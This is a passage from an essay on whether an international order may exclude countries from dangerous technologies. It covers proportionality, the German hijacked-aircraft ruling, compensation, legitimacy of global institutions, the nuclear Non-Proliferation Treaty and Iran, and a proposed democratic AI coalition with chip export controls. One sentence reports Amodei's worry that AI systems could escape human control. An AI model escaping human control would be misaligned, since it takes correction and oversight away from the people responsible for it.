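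There is disagreement about how far the covenant protects foreigners. In 2018 the committee stated that a country's duty to respect life extends to people abroad whose lives its actions affect directly and foreseeably. This could apply to an embargo on medicine. The United States has long denied that the covenant binds it outside its territory. Another UN committee considered sanctions in 1997 and concluded that people do not lose their basic economic and social rights because their leaders have broken international rules.

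Many courts test restrictions on rights for proportionality. They usually ask four things:

- Does the measure have a legitimate aim?
- Can it help to achieve that aim?
- Is there a less restrictive measure that would work as well?
- Is the benefit great enough to justify the harm?

The last three tests correspond closely to premises 3, 4 and 5 of the survival argument. In the example, exclusion would pass the third test, just as it satisfied premise 4, but would probably fail the fourth, because it would kill 5 million people while providing little more safety than inspections. A court would also expect the government to produce its evidence, which officials can avoid doing when they decide in secret.

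### The hijacked aircraft

Proportionality could still allow a government to kill a few innocent people to save many others. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected this in a case about hijacked aircraft. In January 2003 a man stole a motor glider and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank's tower in Frankfurt. He landed, but this incident and the attacks of 11 September led parliament to pass a law allowing the air force to shoot down a plane if hijackers intended to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them.

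The court struck the law down on 15 February 2006, partly because the constitution did not allow this use of the armed forces. It also held that the law violated the passengers' right to life and human dignity, because a state that shot them down would be treating them as mere objects in an operation to save others.

The judges rejected several arguments that a defender of exclusion might also make. One was that the passengers would die within minutes anyway, but the court held that a short remaining life deserves the same protection as a long one. Another was that people who board a plane implicitly agree to be shot down if it is hijacked, which the court considered unrealistic. It also doubted that officials on the ground could be sure what was happening on board in the short time available. The court held that shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers would not violate their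 right to life or dignity, because they were responsible for the threat, although the constitution's limits on using the armed forces ruled this out too.

If this reasoning applies to exclusion, members may not kill innocent people in a dangerous country merely because more people elsewhere would survive. In one respect an embargo is harder to defend than shooting down the plane, because most of the people it kills would otherwise have lived for many years. But its supporters could argue that banning one technology doesn't treat anyone as an object, even if the ban eventually leads to some deaths.

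The ruling does not settle the case of extinction, because the law concerned attacks that might kill thousands. The court expressly left open whether people could ever have a duty to give up their lives to save the whole political community from destruction. Suppose the hijacked plane carried a virus that would kill everyone on Earth. The passengers would die whatever a fighter pilot did, and if the pilot held fire, their children at home would die too. It is hard to believe that dignity would require the pilot not to shoot. But this case is much simpler than a real exclusion, because the danger is certain, shooting down the plane would definitely remove it, and everyone on board is doomed. None of this is true of an embargo to reduce a 2 per cent risk.

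### A right to be protected

People outside the excluded group have a right to life too. The German court recognised the state's duty to protect potential victims on the ground, but held that the state could use only lawful means. A duty to prevent deaths therefore doesn't automatically permit killing.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which states facing potentially serious and irreversible harm should not postpone preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain. They acknowledge that nobody knows how likely extinction is and that lawyers still debate the principle's exact meaning.

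If Druzin and colleagues are right, members that ignored an existential threat would be violating human rights, so respect for rights doesn't always favour doing less. However, they argue for regulating a technology, which doesn't necessarily mean excluding a group from it. Precaution can also count against exclusion. If shutting a country out might start a race, members can't ignore that danger just because it is uncertain.

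The duty is also owed to people inside the excluded country. Norvia's government fails its citizens when it leaves its laboratories unsafe, so a Norvian mother might welcome foreign pressure on the government. She would have much less reason to welcome an embargo that stopped her child's antibiotics. Members who cared about her right to life would look for measures that secured the laboratories without cutting off the antibiotics.

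### What the excluded are owed

Someone who is justified in harming another may still owe compensation. In 1905 a ship was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm began. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore out, while the waves threw it against the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the state's highest court agreed that the crew had acted prudently. But the ship's owner had to pay $500 for the damage, because the crew had saved his property by damaging someone else's. The International Law Commission's articles similarly leave open whether a state that pleads necessity must compensate others for their losses.

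An order could apply the same principle. If exclusion cost each of the 400 million people in the group $500 a year, full compensation would be $200 billion. Divided among the other 7.6 billion people, this comes to about $26 each, though richer countries should pay more. If the members think this is too much to pay for the extra safety, they can hardly claim that the same safety justifies imposing $500 of losses on each person in the group. Having to pay would also encourage them to look for milder measures and to end the exclusion once it was unnecessary.

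The payments should reach the people who bear the losses. A fisherman who cannot repair his boat engine because nobody may sell him spare parts has a claim to payment, whereas a health minister who vetoed safeguards is liable and should not be repaid for her frozen bank account. If the fisherman's government would steal the money, members could provide fuel, food or medical care through an independent agency.

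Money can't compensate the dead, so no payment would make the exclusion acceptable if it caused 5 million deaths. Members have to prevent those deaths, above all by exempting food and medicine from the embargo. If they can't, the policy does much more harm than the figure of $26 per person suggests.

Members also owe the excluded group a share of the technology's benefits. If a country gives up machines that could make both vaccines and viruses, it should be able to buy the vaccines on the same terms as everyone else. Members owe it this access because its restraint helps make the technology safe for others to use.

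Finally, the excluded group needs protection from the threat, because people who have no access to a technology can still die when someone else misuses it, and they may have given up the means to defend themselves. Members should secure their laboratories at least as well as they expect others to, and warn outsiders of accidents as quickly as they warn each other. If a virus escapes from a member's laboratory, the excluded population should receive treatment at the same time as the members' own citizens.

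## Who may decide which groups are excluded?

An order could have a good reason to exclude a country, limit the exclusion to one technology and pay full compensation, and still have the wrong people making the decision. Somebody has to judge how dangerous Norvia's laboratories are, and the governments most eager to do so would probably be its rivals. Rivals whose companies compete with Norvia's would gain from its exclusion even if its laboratories were safe.

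A rival's accusations are weak evidence if it also accuses harmless countries, even though it may know more than anyone else about a country's weapons because it has the most reason to spy on them. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries have dangerous laboratories. A neutral inspector accuses 18 of them and 8 of the 80 safe countries, so about 69 per cent of the countries it accuses are dangerous. A rival accuses the same 18 but also 48 safe countries, because it benefits when they are shut out. Only about 27 per cent of the countries it accuses are dangerous, which is not much better than the 20 per cent expected from picking countries at random.

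### Judges in their own cause

The English philosopher John Locke based part of his case for government on this kind of bias. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that everyone in a state of nature may punish wrongdoers, but that people favour themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish others too harshly, so they need a known and impartial judge. He warned that an absolute monarch would not solve this problem, because a monarch has the same human failings and would judge his own case with nobody to restrain him. Locke thought independent governments were in a state of nature with each other, so they also need an impartial judge. An international order that let its strongest member alone decide which groups to exclude would have the same problem as absolute monarchy.

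Kant's objection would apply even if the members were unbiased. In the *Doctrine of Right*, he wrote that however good people are, without a shared law each of them has a right to do what seems right to him. If Norvia sincerely believes its laboratories are safe and its neighbours sincerely disagree, neither side has the authority to settle the question for both. If the neighbours coerce Norvia on their own judgement, they subject it to their will, however wise that judgement is. Kant took this as a reason to create a common judge, but he let states act against an unjust enemy until one existed.

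Complete neutrality is impossible when the danger is extinction, because everyone has a stake in the decision, unlike a judge in an ordinary court. The best substitute may be a panel whose members would lose about as much from wrongly excluding Norvia as from wrongly including it. Norvia's commercial rivals would not qualify, nor would the allies who sell it DNA machines.

### Power that nobody can check

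Some philosophers object to power over outsiders even when the people who hold it use it well. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without being forced to consider the other's interests. Even a slave whose kind master never beats him is unfree in this sense. The master could start tomorrow, so the slave has to watch his master's moods and flatter him. Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni, in *What Is a Free State?* (2016), apply republican ideas to states, which can also be dominated by stronger states or by international bodies they do not control.

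On this view, an order that could cut off Calder's medicine at will would dominate Calder even if it never used that power. Calder's government would have to please the members on fishing rights and United Nations votes as well as on laboratories.

A defender of exclusion can reply that Norvia's health minister also dominates people, because foreigners' lives depend on her decisions and nothing forces her to care about them. This is a good reply, and it means that republicans can't simply oppose exclusion. They should want checks on both Norvia's laboratories and the members' power to punish Norvia.

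Pettit does not think all interference is domination. When Ulysses sails past the Sirens, his sailors refuse to untie him from the mast, but they are following instructions he gave them earlier. Similarly, an international order would dominate Norvia less if Norvia had helped write the rules on exclusion before anyone knew which countries would break them.

### A standard for global institutions

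Buchanan, the critic of justice as reciprocity, worked with the political scientist Robert Keohane on how to judge bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule, which means that an institution is morally justified in making rules and penalising those who break them. People subject to a legitimate institution's rules have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they think a particular rule is good.

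An institution can be legitimate without being fully just. People disagree so much about global justice that if they supported only fully just institutions, they would support none, and it would then be harder to make the world more just.

Buchanan and Keohane reject several simpler standards of legitimacy. State consent is not enough, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. Consent by democratic states counts for more, but a weak democracy has little choice but to join the WTO, and democratic governments often disregard foreigners. Global democracy is not feasible, because the world has no common public or political structure to support it.

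Their own standard combines the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights with the conditions in the table. The last column shows how these conditions apply to a body that excludes groups.

| Condition | Meaning | What a body that excludes would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | It does not persist in violating basic human rights, such as physical security and subsistence | Change any embargo that keeps food or medicine from people |
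| Comparative benefit | No feasible and acceptable alternative would do much better | Show that inspections would not work much better than exclusion |
| Integrity | Its conduct broadly matches its stated goals and procedures | Hold members' laboratories to the same rules |
| Openness to challenge | It gives public reasons, and outsiders can get the information they need to contest its actions and goals | Publish its evidence and answer the excluded group |

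Their main example of failed integrity comes from sanctions. Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, the UN allowed Iraq to sell $64.2 billion of oil to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and the UN did not follow its own accountability procedures. An order that exempts food and medicine from an embargo therefore has to supervise the exemption too.

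It also matters whom an institution is accountable to. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. An international order could likewise be fully accountable to its members without being accountable at all to the people it excludes.

Insiders usually know much more than outsiders, so Buchanan and Keohane treat secrecy as evidence that something is wrong. If the seller of a used car won't let a mechanic examine it, the buyer can reasonably assume that the car has a problem. By this reasoning, if members refused to show anyone their evidence against Norvia, others would have grounds to doubt that evidence.

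In extraordinary circumstances, Buchanan and Keohane would accept an institution that failed one or two of the first three conditions, if no better one was available, having none would be bad enough, and the institution was able and willing to correct its faults. Members who feared extinction could appeal to this exception, unless they refused to let anyone review their decisions.

The standard relies heavily on outside journalists, scientists and campaigners to check what the institution does. An excluded country may have few such people, and exclusion could cut them off from colleagues abroad. The members might have to pay independent investigators to do this work.

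### Accountability before and after the act

Buchanan and Keohane had already proposed procedures for a similar decision in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). Preventive force is military action against a harm that is neither happening nor imminent. They think governments may use it only under rules that protect vulnerable countries from unjustified attack and also take account of the dangers of doing nothing. The procedure would work as follows:

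1. A government that wants to use preventive force makes a contract with a diverse group of states.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees to a later evaluation.
3. After the action, an impartial body examines whether its statements were accurate and its actions proportionate.
4. Depending on the findings, the states that acted or the states that opposed action face penalties.

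If the Security Council blocked the action, the government could take its case to a coalition of democratic states that has similar procedures.

A powerful state might refuse to pay a penalty, so it could deposit assets in advance, an arrangement the United States and Iran used in 1981 to settle their hostage crisis. Permanent members of the Security Council might also veto a review they didn't want. To prevent this, the Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural. Procedural votes need nine of the fifteen members and cannot be vetoed.

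A deposit would also discourage self-serving accusations. Suppose the members' companies stand to gain $2 billion if Norvia is excluded, whether or not it is dangerous. The members deposit $10 billion, which Norvia receives if a review finds that they had no good evidence. The expected penalty exceeds the commercial gain if the chance of that finding is above 20 per cent. Members might still make a weak accusation out of fear, but they would no longer expect to profit from it.

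Reviewing a prediction of extinction is harder than reviewing an ordinary accusation. If members exclude Norvia and nothing happens, the exclusion may have worked or there may never have been any danger. If they don't exclude it and everyone dies, nobody will be left to penalise those who opposed the exclusion. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the members had good evidence when they decided, and inspect the laboratories if they can.

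The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows the danger of acting without such procedures. The United States justified it mainly by the threat from weapons of mass destruction. According to The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005), nobody found an active nuclear programme or any stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons, and the disaster would make it nearly impossible to win agreement to another preventive war. After a false alarm, people may be less willing to believe a later warning that is accurate.

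Governments also have a financial reason to seek approval. *The Preventive Use of Force* notes that other countries paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved. The Council did not approve the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the United States was paying more than 80 per cent of the cost itself.

### A league of democracies

Ikenberry and Slaughter (2006), in *Forging a World of Liberty Under Law*, propose a "Concert of Democracies" that could judge when the United Nations fails to. They would first try to reform the UN, for instance by ending the veto on resolutions that authorise direct action in a crisis. If reform failed, the Concert could authorise collective action, including force, by a supermajority vote. Any state could join if it made these pledges:

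- not to use force, or plan to use it, against other members;
- to hold free and fair multiparty elections at regular intervals;
- to guarantee civil and political rights that independent courts can enforce;
- to accept that other states may have to protect a population when its own government is unable or unwilling to.

The case for letting democracies decide which groups to exclude is that their governments have to defend their claims in public. An opposition party can question the intelligence on Norvia's laboratories, and a newspaper can publish a leaked report that contradicts it. A dictator's accusations face no such scrutiny. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has also proposed a coalition of democracies for AI.

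But democracies led the invasion of Iraq. *Democracies must work in concert* (Ikenberry and Slaughter, 2008) argues that a Concert of Democracies would have helped to prevent it, because opposition from friendly democracies would have had more influence on American public opinion. This is possible, but the United States invaded despite open opposition from France and Germany.

Elections also give leaders little reason to avoid harming people who can't vote for them. If an embargo kills Norvian children, Norvians can't vote out the government responsible. The accountability that makes a democracy trustworthy at home is therefore weakest when its government judges outsiders.

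Democracy is also a poor guide to which countries are dangerous. None of the Concert's pledges concerns laboratories, so a democratic Norvia could refuse every inspection and still join. As a member, it would have a say in judging other countries, and its fellow members would have promised not to use force against it. A country ruled by a king would have no vote, even if it secured its laboratories and admitted inspectors.

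Buchanan and Keohane themselves later became sceptical of a democratic coalition. They feared that China and Russia would see it as a hostile alliance and cooperate less on other problems, such as climate change. Ikenberry and Slaughter say they do not want an exclusive club, and they expected a Concert to insist on including China in an expanded Group of Eight, then the main forum of leading industrial countries. If the purpose is survival, the body that makes the rules needs the powerful autocracies even more.

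### Whether existential risk weakens the case for democracy

Rawls thought justice required equal political liberty, including an equal right to vote. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that existential risk gives the parties behind his veil of ignorance a significant reason to drop this requirement. The parties do not know which generation they belong to, so they would want every earlier generation to have guarded against extinction.

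They would also know democracy's weaknesses. A single vote rarely changes anything, so voters have little reason to study complicated risks or to question what their own side believes. Politicians who want to win the next election prefer policies with quick, visible benefits. Nobody knows which political system is best at reducing existential risk, and Porter and Gibbons doubt that it is always democracy. They would allow societies to experiment with alternatives, such as giving more power to well-informed citizens or choosing legislators by lot.

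They would keep all the other liberties in Rawls's theory and would allow political inequality only if it benefited those with less power. They also leave open whether other considerations, such as the self-respect that comes from equal citizenship, outweigh their argument. They accept that existing democracies arguably perform better than existing autocracies, but doubt that democratic institutions are the reason.

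Porter and Gibbons write about constitutions within a country, so their argument applies to an international order only by analogy. If they are right, being a democracy doesn't show that a state is a good judge of existential risk. But their argument gives little support to members who want to decide without hearing outsiders. An experiment with a political system needs someone who can stop it if it fails, and people who have lost their vote may be unable to stop it. It is also hard to know when such an experiment has failed because, as Porter and Gibbons recognise, nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to find out which system handles it best.

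### The standard of civilisation

Powerful states have long judged others by standards they wrote themselves. Gerrit Gong's *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* (1984) reconstructs the test European states used in the nineteenth century. A "civilised" state protected life, property and trade, especially those of foreigners. It had a working bureaucracy, published laws and permanent diplomatic relations, and it followed international law. It also had to conform to European customs, which ruled out practices such as polygamy.

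Countries that failed the test often had to accept unequal treaties. A British merchant accused of a crime in Japan, for instance, would face a British consul instead of a Japanese court. Japan rewrote its legal codes on European models and ended this privilege in 1899. Britain and the United States kept the same privilege in China until 1943. Japan's success shows that a country could pass the test, but the states that judged the results had merchants who benefited whenever a country failed.

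In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), Antony Anghie argues that European lawyers developed the idea of sovereignty itself partly through colonial rule. They treated European customs as universal and other peoples' as backward, and saw the difference as a reason to intervene. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–1885, fourteen governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), Gerry Simpson finds a similar pattern in later efforts to deny some states full standing because of how they are governed.

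Charles Mills makes a related criticism of contract theory. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), he argues that philosophers described an agreement among all people, while the agreement that actually shaped the modern world was among white people, who treated everyone else as less than full persons. Mills adds that those who benefited learned not to notice the injustice. If he is right, members of an order need more than a sincere belief that they are being fair, because their mistakes may consistently favour themselves.

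In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), the German jurist Carl Schmitt argued that a state that claims to fight for humanity is using a universal idea for its own ends. He added that such a state casts its enemy as an outlaw from the human race, which can make a war especially brutal. Members of an international order who exclude a group to save humanity could likewise come to see anyone who objects as an enemy of everyone.

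Schmitt rejected universal standards, and he joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended a German sphere of influence closed to outside powers in 1939. Rejecting those standards therefore does not protect the weak either. An engineered virus could kill everyone, so states that appeal to humanity may be describing the danger accurately, but they still have interests of their own.

The abuse of one criterion does not discredit every criterion. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, often by giving them harder questions than white applicants. Few people conclude from this that driving tests should be abolished, because bad drivers kill people, everyone takes much the same test, and the examiner gains nothing by failing someone. Rejecting every criterion for exclusion would also mean rejecting the arms embargo on apartheid South Africa. The history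 is a reason to distrust vague tests, above all when the judges benefit from failing people and never take the test themselves.

### Safeguards

Members should publish the tests for exclusion before they accuse anyone, and the tests should describe conduct. A test such as "a responsible government" is too vague, because a rival can always find a government irresponsible. Norvia can follow a rule such as "Lock up every machine that can make a virus, and admit inspectors within 48 hours", and inspectors can check whether it has. The same rule must apply to the members' laboratories.

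The accused also need a chance to answer the evidence. In 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it associated with al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's freeze on his assets, partly because nobody had told him what the evidence was. In 2009 the Council created an independent ombudsperson's office to examine requests for removal from the list, and the committee removed Kadi in 2012.

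Some evidence has to stay secret, such as the name of a spy or the method for making a virus. British courts sometimes appoint "special advocates", lawyers with security clearance who see secret evidence and argue on behalf of the person it concerns. They generally can't discuss it with that person afterwards, so this arrangement is worse than an open hearing but better than no hearing. Scientists from neutral countries could play a similar role for Norvia.

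The accusers alone should not appoint the reviewers. For the tribunal that decided claims after the 1981 hostage settlement, the United States and Iran each appointed three of the nine judges, and the other three came from third countries. If powerful states refused to accept a tribunal, an investigator without binding powers could still help. In *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*, Buchanan and Keohane suggest an ombudsperson with broad authority to investigate and publicise possible abuses of drone strikes. In an emergency, members could block a shipment of DNA machines at once and hold the review within a few weeks.

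An exclusion should also expire unless the members renew it. The sanctions that the Security Council imposed on Iraq in 1990 had no end date, so any permanent member could keep them in force by vetoing their removal. An end date would have let a single veto block their renewal instead, which would be dangerous if the threat were real and the excluded state had an ally with a veto. Requiring a two-thirds vote for renewal, with no veto, would prevent one government from deciding alone.

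Finally, the excluded group needs to know how to get back in. The members could promise to readmit Norvia once it had secured all ten laboratories and passed two inspections six months apart. Readmission should then be automatic unless the members produced new evidence, because rivals who profited from Norvia's absence could otherwise keep adding conditions. The members should also set conditions that a government can meet, such as proof that its laboratories are locked, rather than demand proof that the country will never be dangerous, which no government can give.

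## What do the nuclear order and the proposed AI coalitions show?

Governments have argued since 1946 over who may have nuclear weapons, so there are eighty years of evidence on how this kind of exclusion works. There is much less evidence for AI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China since 2022, but the wider AI coalitions and treaties are still only proposals.

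### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. The authority would license and inspect safer activities, and eventually no state would have a bomb.

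The two superpowers disagreed about the order of the steps. Baruch wanted the authority to be working before the United States destroyed its bombs, and to stop any state from using its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a treaty that banned the bomb and required states to destroy existing stocks within three months, and he insisted on keeping the veto. On 31 December the commission backed Baruch by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not proceed without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

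Either sequence would have left one side exposed for a time. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and stopped its weapons programme while its main rival still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb in secret. A rule that eventually treats everyone equally can still be very unequal during the transition, which is what states that distrust each other care about most.

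### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, aimed lower. Its "nuclear-weapon states" are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The bargain has these parts:

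- Non-nuclear members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear material.
- All members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those with the technology should help the others.
- All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, a duty that falls mainly on the five with weapons.

The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament. It was originally due to last 25 years, which gave the non-nuclear members some leverage because they could threaten to let it lapse. They gave up that leverage in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

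The NPT denies nuclear weapons to all its members except the five that tested one before 1967, but it offers the others benefits in return. They also have a say, since review conferences work by consensus, although any of the five can block an amendment. The test-date criterion is unusual because it depends on conduct, yet no other state can now meet it. Japan could keep every promise for a century and still not qualify for the privilege that China has. The only way to end the inequality within the treaty is for the five to disarm.

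### The charge of nuclear apartheid

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to its prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). He argued that the five relied on nuclear weapons for their own security while telling other countries to do without them, and that the 1995 extension had made this division permanent. India's neighbours China and Pakistan both had nuclear programmes, and India had no nuclear-armed ally to protect it. Singh said India would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for all countries.

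The comparison with apartheid is overdrawn. Black South Africans never agreed to apartheid and could not leave it, whereas states chose to join the NPT and may withdraw. India never joined, so it broke no promise by testing. But Singh had a good point about consistency. It is hard to explain why nuclear weapons would make Britain safer but not India, or why they would be too dangerous for India but not for Britain.

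A defender of the treaty can answer that each new arsenal adds to the danger, whoever owns it. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Twenty nuclear powers would make 190 pairs of states that could fight a nuclear war with each other, while today's nine make 36. Most pairs have no quarrel, but accidents and misunderstandings become more likely as the number grows.

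Non-nuclear states also gain from this restraint. Ireland, which had no bomb and no plans for one, began the campaign at the United Nations that led to the treaty. A state that gives up the bomb gets some assurance that its neighbours have done the same, and saves the cost of an arms race. Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear programme that worried the other, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities.

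This defence justifies having few nuclear powers, but not having these five in particular or letting them keep their weapons for ever. Argentina's security improved because Brazil did not build nuclear weapons, and it would have been no worse if Britain had disarmed. Some non-nuclear states, such as Japan and Germany, rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, but most do not.

In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald treats the treaty's troubles as partly a dispute about fairness, in which non-nuclear states object to slow disarmament and to new limits on their access to peaceful nuclear technology. An unequal arrangement is easier to accept if it is temporary and the privileged side is working to end it. On that view, the five recognized nuclear states weaken the treaty whenever they act as though their status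 were permanent.

### Members, holdouts and withdrawals

The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only UN members that have never joined. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and most experts believe that Israel has them, though its government neither confirms nor denies this. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The 191 parties still include North Korea because the others have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid.

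This is a better record than Kennedy feared, although the treaty is only part of the reason, since many states didn't want a bomb or feared losing an ally's protection. Some states gave up weapons. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia.

Ukraine's case has discouraged other states from giving up nuclear weapons. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine might never have been able to use the warheads, because Moscow controlled the launch systems, but a government considering disarmament will still notice that Ukraine gave them up and was later invaded.

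Holdouts have received uneven treatment. After India's first test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to restrict its sale. In 2008 the group agreed to let its members trade with India, which kept its weapons and placed only its civilian reactors under inspection. North Korea received severe sanctions. The two cases differ in important ways, since North Korea broke a treaty it had signed and threatens its neighbours. But Pakistan, which like India had never signed the treaty, did not get the same terms. The United States wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, so the exemption depended on India's usefulness as well as its conduct. The exemption also rewarded a state for arming itself, as in the earlier bargaining example.

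### Iran and the 2026 review conference

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review it. The eleventh conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) recount in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

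In 2026 the main obstacle was a sentence in paragraph 15 of the draft: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." The IAEA's board had found that Iran was not complying with its inspection agreement, and the American delegation insisted on naming Iran in the text. Iran refused to accept this. It also objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no possible compromise and never put the text forward for adoption. An attempt to agree at least on better review procedures also failed, which Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes to opposition from Russia, China and Iran.

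The sentence would have changed little in law, because the treaty already forbids Iran, like every other non-nuclear member, to acquire nuclear weapons. It named one country and added the word "never", which could apply even if Iran lawfully withdrew from the treaty. The Americans saw this as a response to Iran's conduct, while Iran saw two nuclear-armed states attacking a member without nuclear weapons and then asking the other members to condemn the victim.

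Disarmament was another difficulty, besides Iran. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The final version also left out the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean these states may keep their weapons indefinitely. This was close to Singh's complaint, but it came from members in good standing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned the five not to assume that others would keep their promises if the five did not keep theirs.

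Iran has lost the protection of the rule against attack as well as access to a technology. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it again in February 2026. The IAEA had judged Iran's compliance, but the two attackers decided for themselves to use force, and Israel has never joined the treaty. Iran's delegate told the conference that 168 students, who could not have been liable for their government's uranium, had died in their classrooms on the first day of the second war.

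The attacks may have slowed Iran's programme, but they have also given it a reason to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under Article 10, a member may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During the 2026 war, Iranian legislators introduced a bill to withdraw. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes one of them as saying that membership had brought no benefit and had not protected the country from attack by nuclear powers. He added that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons had not changed.

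Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate in November about whether Iran should leave the treaty. According to *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the head of the parliament's national security committee said later that month that parliament could pass a withdrawal law very quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave. Iran had already suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in September 2025. If it leaves the treaty, inspectors will have no right to see the nuclear programme that causes the most concern.

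### Amodei's coalition

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could change the balance of power even more than nuclear weapons did. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with ten million assigned to military strategy and ten million to building drones. He suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also worries that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, that AI systems could escape human control, and that dictators could use AI to make their power permanent.

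His answer is a coalition that would begin with democracies. Its members would:

- share advanced chips, and the machines that make them, with each other and deny both to adversaries;
- coordinate their safety rules for the most powerful models;
- speed up the spread of AI's benefits among themselves, for example by approving new drugs together;
- defend each other against hostile uses of AI;
- reject the use of AI for repression at home.

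Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards. Amodei wants to make membership steadily more attractive and staying outside less so, ideally until the whole world joins. If that proves impossible, he thinks the coalition would still leave democracies best placed to contain repressive governments.

The coalition would therefore withhold a technology and some benefits from outsiders, who would have no voice in its standards. Outsiders would keep the ordinary legal protection against attack. They would also have a clearer way in than under the NPT, where no latecomer can gain the status of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. But Amodei does not say who would judge whether a country had met the standards. The governments whose companies make the chips probably would.

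Only part of Amodei's case is a survival argument. A rule that requires safety tests for dangerous models protects everyone, and any kind of government could follow it. The rule against repression has a different purpose. If China accepted every safety test but went on watching and censoring its citizens, it would still not qualify for the coalition. Amodei could reply that a dictatorship nobody can ever overthrow would permanently damage civilisation's prospects. This worry is serious, but the reply needs evidence that AI would make such a regime permanent and that denying it chips would prevent this.

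### Chip export controls

The coalition would extend existing controls on advanced chips. Training a powerful AI model takes enormous numbers of these chips, and a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands dominate their production. Governments can therefore control chips more easily than ideas about AI, much as they can control uranium more easily than knowledge of physics.

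Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents the controls as a success. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It quotes executives of Chinese companies who say the shortage of chips is their main constraint. Anthropic thinks American AI companies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States closed the gaps in its controls.

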